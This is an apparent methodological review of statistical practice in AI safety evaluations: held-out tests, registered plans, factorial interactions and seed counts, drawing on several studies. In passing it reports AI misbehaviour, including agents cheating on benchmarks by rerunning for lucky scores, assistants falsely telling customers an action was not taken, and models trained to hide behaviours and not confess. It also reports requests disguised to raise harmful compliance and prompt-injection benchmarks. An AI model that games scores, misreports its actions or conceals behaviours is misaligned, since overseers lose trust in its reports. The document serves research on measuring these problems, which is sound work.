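Machine-learning researchers usually rely on held-out data. They fit candidate models on a training set, choose one using a validation set, and measure its performance on a test set. Hofman and colleagues stress that researchers should use the test set only once. If researchers change the model after a disappointing test score and test it again on the same set, the new score is no longer an unbiased estimate of how the model will do on new data.

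Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied this approach to safety training on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 acted as researchers, trying to train small open models to avoid ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and saw how each method scored on three to five benchmarks, but did not see the test questions.

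For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The geometric mean used to combine the benchmarks is zero if any of the values is zero, so a method that did nothing on one benchmark got no credit for the others.

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. For prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model is processing, the held-out benchmark tested an agent using tools instead. On all ten failures, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. When Chen and colleagues let the agents tune on a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

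This protects against a problem that registration alone does not prevent. The winning method for each failure was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was. A test on new questions removes most of this advantage, because a method that was lucky the first time is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent tried to exploit such luck by rerunning the same model in the hope of a higher score.

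Each agent also had to describe its method before training, and the system froze the description before anyone saw a result, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterwards. But freezing the descriptions doesn't prevent someone from picking the luckiest of 150 methods.

Held-out tests have limits too. Chen and colleagues wanted to try one method per failure on larger models and in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and converses with the model. For each failure, they chose the method among the leading ones that scored best on the hidden benchmark. They acknowledge that this turned the benchmark into a validation set, leaving Petri as the only test they had not used to select methods. In Petri, the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

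A held-out test also misses any effect it doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues used three standard benchmarks to check that training hadn't damaged the models' other abilities, but with so few questions that a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten reported methods, by up to 12 points.

Vaccaro replies that researchers who experiment on AI agents have no test set to hold out "when the experiment is the evaluation". The automated researchers produced trained models, which others could test on something new. Vaccaro's anchoring experiment produced only a measurement. Adding new questions would have extended the experiment without checking how she chose the prompts or the index.

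A comparison of safety tools falls between these cases. The developer should set the filter's threshold on some tasks and measure its effect on others. But testing on new tasks doesn't restrict the choice of judge, refusal rule or contrast. Vaccaro is right that something has to replace the test set for these choices, and a registered plan is the obvious candidate.

Hofman and colleagues propose registering a study twice, with the researcher free to explore in between. The first registration, before training, fixes the question, the outcome, the division of the data, the metric and the baselines. The second comes just before the researcher opens the test set. Hofman and colleagues had machine-learning researchers use a template for these registrations on a practice problem, then interviewed them. The participants saw important strengths in the template, and Hofman and colleagues think several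 might have produced biased estimates without it. The interviews suggest that biased estimates are a real risk among practising researchers, but they can't show how much registration would improve published results.

### Harder tasks in a banking study

Three registered studies from the second half of 2026, all of them preprints, make it possible to check these arguments against what researchers did with their plans. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested whether the scaffold (which Huyut calls a harness) changes how often an AI assistant breaks a bank's conduct rules. Four models with public weights each ran in five scaffolds on 156 cases, which gave 3,120 episodes. The scaffolds were:

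- a pipeline that looked up all the relevant facts before the model decided
- a loop in which the model called tools one at a time
- the same loop, with the bank's manual available only through a search tool
- the same loop, with a long and harmless customer history added
- the same loop, with a second copy of the model reviewing each action and message

A program scored each episode from the actions the assistant took and the messages it sent. It counted violations separately from over-refusals, in which the assistant failed to do something the rules required.

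Huyut hashed the hypotheses, outcomes and tests before any run. In the first pilot of 560 episodes, the assistants handled between 97.3% and 100% of cases correctly in every scaffold, which left the scaffolds almost no room to differ. Huyut then made the tasks harder but kept the models, scaffolds, outcomes and hypotheses. Huyut expanded the manual from eleven sections to forty. Customers now made compound requests, gave calendar dates instead of the number of days that had passed, and sent a scripted second message, in which they objected if the correct response was to refuse.

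A second pilot of 780 episodes followed, and Huyut kept these episodes as a quarter of the final data. Huyut had already committed to this in the plan, and had registered that the experiment would continue only if a program could read the assistants' final messages. Keeping the episodes could have been a problem if Huyut had instead decided to continue because the pilot favoured a hypothesis.

In the main results, the average share of cases handled correctly ranged from 87.3% with the searchable manual to 92.1% with the reviewer. For one model, the best and worst scaffolds were 11.5 points apart, while for another Huyut detected no difference. The test of whether the scaffold's effect depends on the model gave a p-value of 0.07, which Huyut calls suggestive. The reviewer reduced violations from 9.6% to 6.4%.

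Huyut set the predictions in advance, so readers can see which ones failed. Huyut expected the reviewer to cause more over-refusals, but the over-refusal rate was 1.6% without it and 1.4% with it. Huyut also expected the tool loops to break step-order rules more often than the pipeline, but the loops almost never broke them.

Registering a prediction in advance can add little when the theory behind it is weak. Earlier studies disagreed on whether a long, harmless history makes agents break more rules or fewer. Huyut registered the more conventional prediction, that violations would rise, and left the interpretation open. Violations rose from 9.6% to 11.1%, but the study gives no strong reason to expect the same from other agents.

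The amendment deserves more attention than the pilot data because it influences which mistakes appear. Huyut made the tasks harder because every scaffold was scoring near the ceiling, which doesn't obviously favour one scaffold over another. In the main run, failures were concentrated in two groups of rules that require the assistant to count days between dates, and Huyut presents date arithmetic as the common failure. In the first pilot, customers had given the number of days, so the amendment probably created much of this difficulty.

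The same caution applies to Huyut's most striking exploratory result. In 26% of the violations, two AI judges agreed that the assistant had taken an action and then told the customer it had not. This often happened after the scripted second message, which was written as if the assistant had refused. Huyut accepts that this message may have prompted the denial.

### A scoring fault in an agent benchmark

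At Nanjing University of Science and Technology, Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used a benchmark called τ-bench. In each episode an agent serves a customer, played by another language model, by looking up and changing records in a database. Chen's registered experiment varied whether the customer wrote in English or Chinese:

30 tasks × 2 languages × 6 customer models × 4 agents × 3 repetitions = 4,320 episodes

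The design held, but the scores were wrong. The benchmark judged an agent's success by carrying out the correct solution in the database and comparing the result with the agent's. It then left the correct solution in place. This was harmless in the benchmark's own software, which never read the database again. But Chen's software scored each episode a second time after it had ended, so it compared the correct solution with itself, and an agent that said goodbye without doing anything would pass the database check.

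Chen fixed this by replaying every recorded action on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the originals, which is good evidence that the replay was accurate. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents' rates fell by 24 to 34 points, and the agent that had ranked first dropped to third.

This is Chen's main finding, and it supports the critics. A registered plan had locked in a faulty test, and the registration process would not have revealed the fault. A specification curve based on the same scores would have had the same fault. The complete records made the correction possible, as advocates of open data would expect.

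The plans were more useful in experiments Chen added later on what he calls collapse, in which an agent sends at least five almost empty replies in a row without using a tool. For one agent in the retail tasks, Chinese-speaking customers raised the collapse rate from 6.5% to 13.2%. Before repeating the comparison on airline tasks, Chen specified how he would interpret either outcome. The effect reversed, with the rate falling from 9.7% in English to 4.3% in Chinese, and Chen concluded that the retail result did not generalise.

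Chen had also proposed that the agent failed when it had to handle error messages from its tools. He therefore predicted that, of the three kinds of document the agent reads, translating the error messages would matter most. Translating them had the smallest effect, lowering the collapse rate by 5.3 points, compared with 9.2 points for translating the tool descriptions. Unlike the prediction about customer history in the banking study, this one was based on an explanation of why the failure happens, so the result counts against that explanation.

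Two parts of the later experiments changed. The airline experiment was to include an agent from another company, but that agent never collapsed in a pilot of 120 episodes. Chen had registered a stopping rule for this situation and dropped the agent, which halved the experiment. The rule was sensible, because an agent that hardly ever collapses can't show much about what causes collapse. But if the agent's true collapse rate were 2.5%, a pilot of 120 episodes would still show no collapses about one time in twenty. The decision also left the finding dependent on a single agent, and Chen says validation on an independent model remains open.

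The other change was to the sample size. Chen had planned to have an AI judge check 200 collapsed episodes, but the archive held only 106, so the judge checked all of them, along with 106 matched episodes that had not collapsed. It agreed with the original labels on 98% of the 212 episodes, not counting those it couldn't classify.

Chen reports both changes as deviations and publishes a numbered log, but the preprint describes the changes inconsistently. The methods section describes one dropped agent and one changed sample, while a later passage refers to two dropped arms, so readers need to check the original plan and the log as well as the author's summary.

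### A privacy audit without its registered test

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*, tested their prediction that questions invoking a cultural stereotype would extract more personal data from an AI system than neutral questions. The system searched documents about fictitious people and passed the relevant ones to a language model, which wrote an answer. The researchers compared 100 pairs of questions for each of four cultural groups. One question might describe a person as coming from "a religious immigrant family", while its pair used a neutral phrase such as "a Spanish-speaking family".

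The locked plan was to ask the system to summarise the information, pass the answers through Llama Guard 3, an AI safety filter, and count the personal data that got through. The researchers never ran this test. Instead, they asked for the data directly, replaced the filter with a program that recognises patterns such as phone numbers, and counted the personal data in the model's answers before any filtering.

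They changed the question because the summaries leaked data in 96% to 100% of cases before filtering, which left little room for a difference. That is a reasonable concern, but the registered outcome was measured after filtering, when the rates might have been lower. The only reason they logged for leaving out Llama Guard was that pattern matching is the usual defence in deployed systems. The change also matters because the registered outcome measured the data that would reach an attacker, while the reported one measures what the model writes before the defence acts.

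Li and colleagues tested four groups, so they required a p-value below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Only the Latin American group met this threshold, with a p-value of 0.006, but the effect was in the opposite of the predicted direction. Stereotyped questions leaked data in 70% of cases, compared with 80% for neutral ones.

They then found two reasons to distrust this result. The neutral questions used only three phrases, and when they tried seven others, the leak rate fell to 70% and the difference disappeared. They had also counted a person's name as leaked data even though the question already contained it. In 17 of the 20 stereotyped questions about names in this group, the answer repeated the name from the question. When they left names out, no group passed the threshold.

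Li and colleagues' experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 11 points, or 13 without names, so they report that they detected no effect without claiming that none exists. They list eight deviations from their plan, including using 43 stereotype phrases in total instead of about 150 per group, and describe none of their results as confirmatory.

The plan limited what Li and colleagues could claim, even though it did not keep the study on course. Without it, they could have presented the 10-point difference as a discovery that stereotypes make models more cautious. Readers cannot yet independently verify the original plan, which Li and colleagues say they locked in their own repository before the pilot and promise to deposit publicly after anonymous review.

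### What the researchers had seen

Whether a change weakens a study depends largely on what the researchers knew when they made it. The table lists the main changes in the three studies.

| Study | Change | Results already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Kept the second pilot's episodes | None; the plan already required it |
| Banking | Made the tasks harder | Scores of 97.3% or more in every scaffold |
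| Agent benchmark | Dropped one agent | No collapses in 120 pilot episodes |
| Agent benchmark | Checked 106 collapsed episodes instead of 200 | The number of collapsed episodes available |
| Agent benchmark | Corrected the scores | All 4,320 original scores |
| Privacy audit | Asked for the data directly | Leak rates of 96% to 100% with the planned wording |
| Privacy audit | Replaced the filter and counted leaks before filtering | Not stated |
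| Privacy audit | Left names out of the count | Answers that repeated the name in the question |
| Privacy audit | Tried new neutral phrases | The one significant difference |

Only the first decision was clearly blind to the results. Chen saw a result before dropping the agent, but he was following a registered rule. He had seen every score before he corrected them, but the replay left him little choice over the new ones. Huyut had seen only that the tasks were too easy, but could have made them harder in many ways. Li and colleagues knew the most and had the most freedom when they changed the outcome and the neutral phrases, so they were right to call the results exploratory.

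Huyut could have avoided most of the difficulty with a rule like Chen's. The original plan could have included a second, harder set of cases and a commitment to switch to it if the assistants handled more than, say, 95% of the pilot cases correctly. Huyut would then have responded to the pilot result without choosing the new tasks after seeing it.

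## The case for judging each configuration separately

A developer can follow a registered plan exactly and still install the wrong tool if the plan's main result is an average over conditions that the developer will never run together. Whoever operates the finished system has one model, one set of safeguards and one mix of tasks. Critics of averages say the operator should choose a tool based on the result for that configuration.

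### The operator's own mix

Suppose a tool lowers the rate of unsafe actions by 15 percentage points for requests in English and raises it by 5 points for requests in Japanese. With equal numbers of runs in each language, the main effect is (−15 + 5) / 2 = −5 points, so the tool looks worth having.

Now take an operator with 90% of its use in condition 2:

0.1 × (−15) + 0.9 × 5 = +3 points

Out of 1,000 tasks, the tool prevents 15 unsafe actions in the 100 English tasks and adds 45 in the 900 Japanese tasks. At these rates, it reduces unsafe actions overall only for an operator with more than a quarter of its tasks in English.

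*Reconciling design-based and model-based causal inferences for split-plot experiments* (2021) defines a main effect as an average that gives every level of the other factor equal weight, so it depends on which levels the experimenter included. If the experiment had a third condition in which the tool also added 5 points, the main effect would shrink from −5 to −1.7, even though the tool's effects in the original two conditions would be the same.

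An operator who knows the separate effects, and not just the average, can also choose to run the tool only on English requests, if the system can recognise the language of a request. This lowers the overall rate by 1.5 points, whereas running the tool on every request raises it by 3.

Even a correctly weighted average can mislead if the mix of configurations changes. Attackers can change that mix, for example by writing in Japanese once they learn that the tool fails in that language.

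The most striking claim that a safety tool can help in one setting and do harm in another concerns language.

### A safety prompt in 16 languages

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), a preprint by a forensic psychiatrist, describes simulations of groups of ten people in a closed residential facility. Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, played all ten. They talked for 15 turns while the facility made increasingly coercive demands, some of them sexual. Fukui varied how many of the ten received a safety prompt of about 200 tokens, which told them to refuse harmful requests and resist group pressure.

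The outcome was a "collective pathology index" that a program computed from each conversation:

index = z(asides) + z(sexual terms) − z(protective terms)

Each z is how many standard deviations a value is above or below an average. Asides are utterances with text in brackets or between asterisks, which Fukui treats as private thought. A higher score is supposed to mean a sicker group.

The first study tested five shares of prompted agents in two languages, with 15 runs per cell, each a newly sampled conversation. As the share went from none to all, the index fell from +1.27 to −1.22 in English. In Japanese it rose from −0.52 to +1.00, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". Averaged over the two languages, the index fell by about 0.5, so anyone who reported only the main effect would have recommended the prompt for both.

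Fukui describes all four of the preprint's studies as preregistered in the abstract, but calls this one exploratory in the methods section. The second study had a registered plan. It covered 16 languages and five shares of prompted agents, with 15 runs per cell, and Fukui analysed 1,174 of the 1,200 planned runs. Fukui first ran the two extremes, with no agents or all agents prompted, and sorted the languages by whether the index had gone up or down, which gave eight in each group. Fukui then registered the hypotheses and started on the three intermediate shares 17 minutes later.

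The registered test found that the index responded differently in the two groups, with a p-value of 0.0003. But the sorting had already guaranteed some difference at the extremes, and the test seems to include those first-stage runs. If it does, chance differences between languages were used both to form the groups and to test them. The new runs alone give much weaker support. In the preprint's cell averages, the index rose by 0.11 between the 30% and 70% shares in the first group and fell by 0.10 in the second. If each language is treated as one observation, that gap of 0.21 has a standard error of 0.22. Any real gap would be smaller over this narrower range of shares, but these figures can't distinguish the gap from zero.

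The second study did not confirm a reversal either. The prompt lowered the index in one group, and the upward slope in the other was small and not statistically significant. A supplementary table lists large increases for some languages, such as 1.87 for Dutch and 1.52 for Italian, but the averages in the same rows differ by only 0.19 and 0.01.

The index itself is a bigger problem. Of its three parts, only the asides differed significantly between the groups. Sexual and protective terms did not differ detectably. The split between languages survived 27 different weightings of the parts, but all of them included the asides. So the finding is mainly that prompted agents put more text in brackets or asterisks in some languages, which could be a sign of trouble or a feature of Llama's style in those languages. The keyword counts agreed well with hand labels on 200 utterances, but they don't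 distinguish a refusal that mentions a sexual act from an agreement to it.

Fukui reports a second index, for "dissociation", that rose with the prompt in 15 of the 16 languages. The index adds the protective terms and subtracts the sexual ones, so a prompt that worked as intended would raise it.

The Japanese increase did not appear in the two other models Fukui tested, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, with ten runs per cell. The prompt was in English throughout, so, as Fukui acknowledges, Llama may have been responding to the mismatch between its English instructions and the Japanese conversation. An operator who serves Japanese users has good reason to test a safety prompt in Japanese, but this study gives little reason to expect the prompt to do harm.

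### Auditing tools and the models they examine

The evidence from auditing is firmer, because the outcome is easier to interpret. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and then tested which tools helped an AI investigator to find them. There were 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. For each behaviour they trained four models, crossing two factors:

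- how the model learned the behaviour (from example conversations or from artificial documents)
- how it learned not to confess when asked (by ordinary supervised training or by a more effective method called KTO)

In each audit, the investigator talked to a model, used whatever tools it had, and finished with up to ten guesses. The audit succeeded if a classifier judged that one of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 tool configurations on each of 56 models and ran 16 audits per combination, for a total of 11,648 audits. Each set of 16 repeated the audit on the same trained model.

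Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in about 37% of audits. The two best tools raised this to over 50%. In both, a second language model writes many varied prompts and collects the target's responses. In one case, a model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, so the investigator usually saw nothing odd. When a tool asked the model to write users' messages itself, the model produced lines such as one introducing a researcher from Anthropic. The investigator sent these back as real messages, and the behaviour appeared.

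White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, helped mainly with the easier targets. The best of them was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours in models that had learned from documents and had only the ordinary training against confessing. On one behaviour, quietly opposing AI regulation, it raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. A company that looked only at the overall ranking might discard a tool that finds something nothing else does, but if it looked only at this result, it might buy a tool that does little on the models it most needs to audit.

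Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations, and that more effective training against confessing made auditing harder. These differences held across behaviours and tools, so they are more convincing than the result from any single cell. With 16 audits, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. Their summary mentions no registered plan, so comparisons between particular tools on particular behaviours are best read as exploratory.

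A tool's effect also depended on the investigator. Some tools produced clear evidence when the researchers examined the output directly, but the investigator did no better with them. It often followed false leads, or used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation. Another investigator might use the same tools better, which would change the ranking.

### One pipeline effect in three parts

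Many AI systems use a planner, a model that turns a request into steps, and an executor, a model that carries them out. To test whether this arrangement is less safe, researchers usually compare it with sending the request straight to one model. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues split that comparison into parts. They wrote 30 harmful requests and a second version of each that disguised it as routine work. For example, giving an attacker administrator rights became processing an access request for a ticket. They ran each request three times in five conditions, without real tools, and a language model judged whether the executor complied.

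| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original request, sent directly | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| 2. Disguised request, sent directly | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| 3. Disguised, planner's output sent as an ordinary message | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| 4. Original, planner's output presented as approved | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
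| 5. Disguised, planner's output presented as approved | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the usual comparison of conditions 1 and 5 gives an effect of exactly zero because three separate effects cancel out. The disguise raised compliance by 21 points, the planner lowered it by 23, and telling the executor that the plan had approval raised it by 2. The planner helped mostly by refusing, so an operator who replaced it with one that refuses less could lose that protection, and the overall comparison would not have revealed this risk.

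Gemini was the safest of the four when it received the original request directly, complying 8.9% of the time. In the full pipeline it complied 38.9% of the time, more than four times as often. With Gemini as planner as well as executor, the rate was 75.6%. Liu and colleagues advise operators to test the pair of models they intend to deploy, and these figures support them. (Claude's column isn't quite comparable with the others, because GPT-4o-mini did its planning while Claude planned for the other three.)

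How Gemini's 30 points are divided among the components depends on the order in which the components are added. In the sequence of conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, the disguise is added before the pipeline and accounts for 14 points. Conditions 4 and 5 also differ only in the disguise, but there it adds just 1 point, because the pipeline had already raised compliance to 37.8% with the original wording. If these estimates are right, an operator who has already installed the pipeline would gain very little from a filter that catches disguised requests.

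These differences may not be real. With only 30 requests, none of the 12 separate contrasts (three for each executor) stayed significant after correction for multiple tests, although Gemini's overall rise did. Results also depended on the judge. On a smaller sample, the disguise's effect on GPT-4o-mini was +27 points when GPT-4o-mini judged and −3 when Claude did. Adding 84 requests adapted from other benchmarks gave a clearer estimate of the disguise's effect, which was about +16 points for GPT and Gemini, +24 for DeepSeek and zero for Claude. The paper doesn't mention pre-registration.

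A further test by Liu and colleagues raises a difficulty with judging each configuration separately. They changed one sentence of the executor's instructions, telling it to evaluate the plan independently instead of saying that the planner had validated it. GPT's compliance fell from 60% to 13%, and DeepSeek's from 60% to 23%. If one sentence can matter that much, almost any update creates a new configuration, and even the operator's careful test of the old one may no longer apply.

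### Analyses that leave out the interaction

Economists have had a version of this argument about trials of social programmes. They often estimate the effects of two treatments, A and B, by fitting an equation in which A and B are 1 when present and 0 when absent:

outcome = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃AB + error

In the long model, the coefficient b₁ is the effect of A without B, and b₃ is the interaction. The short model leaves out the b₃ term. If half the runs at each level of A also have B, the short model's estimate for A is b₁ + b₃/2, which is the main effect.

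The two-condition example fits the same equation, with A as the tool and B as 1 in condition 2. Then b₁ is −15 and b₃ is +20. The short model estimates the tool's effect as −15 + 0.5 × 20 = −5. For the operator with 90% of its use in condition 2, the average effect is −15 + 0.9 × 20 = +3.

In the peer-reviewed article *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) examined 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen used the short model, which has more power than the long model when the interaction is zero, but otherwise leads to incorrect inferences about what a treatment adds to "business-as-usual", where nobody introduces the other treatment. A government deciding whether to start one programme usually wants that comparison. The short model still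 estimates the main effect correctly, but it is a mistake to present that effect as the answer to the government's question.

Testing for an interaction first seldom settles whether one exists, because most experiments are too small to detect it, as Muralidharan and colleagues also find. They recommend leaving the combined cell empty when the goal is to estimate the effect of each treatment alone. In the earlier example of a filter and a critic, the developer would divide the 80 runs among three cells (neither tool, filter only, critic only), with about 27 in each. The standard error for the filter alone would fall from 3.2 points to 2.7.

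That is good advice for a government that will only run one of the programmes. But AI developers tend to use several safeguards together, so the combined cell may be the system they plan to release. If a developer already uses a critic, the critic is part of its business-as-usual baseline.

### When a single cell can be the target

None of this rules out a registered factorial experiment. A single comparison between two cells can be the estimand if the developer names it in advance and gives it enough runs. The sample plan for the filter did both, with 64 runs per cell.

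The main obstacle to judging each configuration separately is the number of runs required. For six models and four kinds of task, testing each of the 24 combinations with 64 runs with the tool and 64 without takes 24 × 2 × 64 = 3,072 runs. Estimating the tool's main effect with the same precision takes 128. Most operators care about only one or two of the combinations and can test those properly, but the choice is harder for a provider that serves all 24.

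Small experiments designed to cover everything produce misleading interaction estimates. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that a statistically significant interaction estimate is likely to be much too large. In the filter and critic example, the true interaction was 5 points and the estimate's standard error was 4.5 points, so an estimate had to exceed about 8.8 points to be significant at the 5% level. Any significant estimate in the right direction would therefore have overstated the interaction by at least 75%.

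Averages are also useful because an auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour doesn't know how the model acquired it, and so can't look up the matching cell in *AuditBench*. The best first choice is a tool that does well on average across the plausible targets, weighted by how likely the auditor thinks each one is.

The same applies to a new, untested model. Suppose a tool's true effects on existing models average −5 points, with a standard deviation of 8 between models. If the new model resembles the others and the effects are roughly normally distributed, the tool has about a one in four chance of making the new model less safe. The provider needs both the average and the spread to calculate this, and can't estimate either from an experiment on one configuration.

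A provider also has to ship the tool either on or off by default, usually before knowing how each customer will use it. In the two-condition example, if the provider expects 60% of use to fall in condition 1, the tool's average effect is 0.6 × (−15) + 0.4 × 5 = −7 points, so it should be on by default. The provider should also publish the effect for each condition, so that a customer who works mostly in condition 2 knows to switch it off.

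## What seeds measure and how many are needed

Each estimate comes from a limited number of runs, whether a developer studies one configuration or averages over many, so another set of runs would give a different figure. The size of the difference depends on the number of seeds and on what changes from one seed to the next.

### Training, sampling and environment seeds

A training seed sets the random choices a program makes while a model learns, such as the order in which it sees the examples. A sampling seed sets the words that a trained model outputs. An environment seed sets the situation the model faces, such as the customer's request or the positions of the players in a game.

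| What a new seed changes | Claim that repeated seeds can support |
|---|---|
| The trained model | This training method makes models safer |
| The responses of one trained model | This particular model is safer with the filter |
| The simulated situation | The filter works across the situations this simulator produces |

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the effects of training and sampling randomness separately. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction datasets, repeating each combination with five training seeds. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. They measured the effect of sampling by testing the same fine-tuned model five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the effect of training by comparing the five models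 trained with different seeds at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word.

In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data for the same time but with different seeds scored from 0.73 to 0.82. A developer who trained one model with a safety measure and one without could therefore see a nine-point benefit from a measure that does nothing. Some of that range is probably sampling noise, because the scores seem to come from the tests at temperature 0.7. With 440 independent responses and a score near 0.78, sampling alone would make the highest and lowest of five scores differ by about 4.6 points on average. The training seed probably explains much of the remainder, but the figure doesn't isolate its effect.

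In *AuditBench*, the 16 audits per combination repeated the sampling but not the training, so they can't show whether a tool would do as well on a second model trained in the same way.

Some experiments also contain a seed that nobody chose. In the preprint *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) found one in Agent Security Bench, which tests whether agents fall for prompt injection. In each of its 400 cases, an agent has two harmless tools and one that belongs to an attacker. The order in which the agent sees them depends on Python's hash seed, a number drawn anew each time the program starts. When they changed only this number, an average of 14% of Llama-3.1-8B's results changed. The share of successful attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points, because most of the changes cancelled out.

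Fixing every seed doesn't always make a run repeatable. Bounite and Iklassov sent identical tests to two Gemini models on the provider's servers, and 8% to 14% of the results changed when they repeated the tests.

### Why more tasks cannot replace seeds

Suppose a cell has S seeds, and the developer tests m tasks under each. The variance of the cell's average has two parts:

variance = between-seed variance / S + within-seed variance / (S × m)

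The between-seed variance is how much the true rate of unsafe actions differs from one seed to another. The within-seed variance is the remaining scatter from task to task under one seed. Adding tasks reduces only the within-seed contribution to the variance of the estimated rate, so that variance never falls below the between-seed variance divided by S, the number of seeds.

In the filter and critic example, a run had a standard deviation of 10 points, or a variance of 100. Suppose each seed gives a newly trained agent and each run has 100 tasks. At an unsafe rate of about 40%, a plausible within-seed variance is 2,300 squared points per task. If the between-seed variance is 77, the variance of one run is 77 + 2,300/100 = 100, as before. The table shows the standard error of the cell's average for several designs.

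| Seeds | Tasks per seed | Total task attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6.3 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2.0 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 1.6 points |

With 20 seeds, using ten times as many tasks lowers the standard error by only 0.2 points, while doubling the seeds lowers it by 0.6. With three seeds, the standard error would still be 5.1 points even with unlimited tasks.

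The formula gives the number of tasks per model that reaches a given precision at the lowest cost. If a training run costs as much as 1,000 tasks, that number is √(1,000 × 2,300/77) ≈ 170, and the rest of the budget should go to more models. Developers are tempted to train only a few models and test each one at length, because training a model costs far more than running a task.

If a model handles each task separately, its responses under one sampling seed are independent, so the between-seed variance is zero and extra tasks are as good as extra seeds. The score on a run of 100 separate tasks would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so a developer who measures 10 points should look for something the tasks share. For example, an agent might carry a memory from one task to the next and repeat an early mistake.

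The formula also assumes that the developer cares only about these tasks or draws new ones for every seed. If every seed uses the same 100 tasks and the developer wants to make a claim about other tasks, the formula needs a third term, the between-task variance divided by m, which more seeds can't reduce.

### Sample sizes

For a comparison between two cells, such as filter and no filter, what matters is the standard error of the difference. With three seeds in each arm of the comparison, it is

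√(100/3 + 100/3) ≈ 8.2 points

and with 20 seeds it is the 3.2 points calculated earlier. Three seeds are worse than these figures suggest, because the developer has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs. A 95% interval therefore extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. If the filter seemed to lower the unsafe rate by 15 points, the interval would run from a fall of 38 points to a rise of 8.

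To plan an experiment, the developer chooses the smallest effect worth detecting and how often the experiment should detect it. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in total. For an effect of 5 points, the number of seeds per arm is

2 × 10² × 2.8² / 5² ≈ 63

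This is a normal approximation, which treats the standard deviation as known. Having to estimate it raises the number to 64, the figure in the sample plan. With three seeds per arm, the experiment would detect a 5-point effect less than one time in ten.

The number of seeds needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so a developer who estimates it badly will get the sample size very wrong. Small pilots give imprecise estimates. If a pilot with three seeds per arm gives a standard deviation of 10 points, the true value could easily be anywhere from 6 to 29, so the developer might need about 20 seeds per arm or more than 500. A pilot with 20 seeds per arm narrows the range to between 8 and 13.

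Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train agents by trial and error, argued about this several years earlier, including in two peer-reviewed papers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues accepted that many laboratories could do only a handful of runs. They asked researchers to report intervals instead of single scores and to use averages that a few extreme runs can't dominate. Reporting results this way shows readers how uncertain a result from three seeds is, but doesn't remove the uncertainty.

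In the preprint *Placement Is Free, Composition Is Not*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) built language models from four types of layer and tested whether the order of the layers affected validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text. With two training seeds per arrangement, two ways of spreading the types through the model had clearly different losses, a result the researchers admit they wanted because it was more marketable. The difference disappeared with four seeds, and with eight it was 0.16%, a third of the threshold they had set before running the final seeds.

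If two arrangements are equally good and each gets two runs, both runs of one will beat both runs of the other a third of the time, so such a result is weak evidence of a difference. With four runs each, all four runs of one will beat all four of the other by chance about 3% of the time. Kim and colleagues recommend making no claim on fewer than four seeds, although their follow-up on larger models used only three per arrangement.

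Their title goes slightly too far in the other direction. The averages and standard deviations they report give a 95% interval of about −0.1% to +0.4% for the difference. That rules out a penalty as large as the 0.59% they found when they grouped each type of layer together, but it doesn't show that the order makes no difference. They measured prediction loss, and the spread between seeds may differ for a safety outcome.

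### Matched seeds

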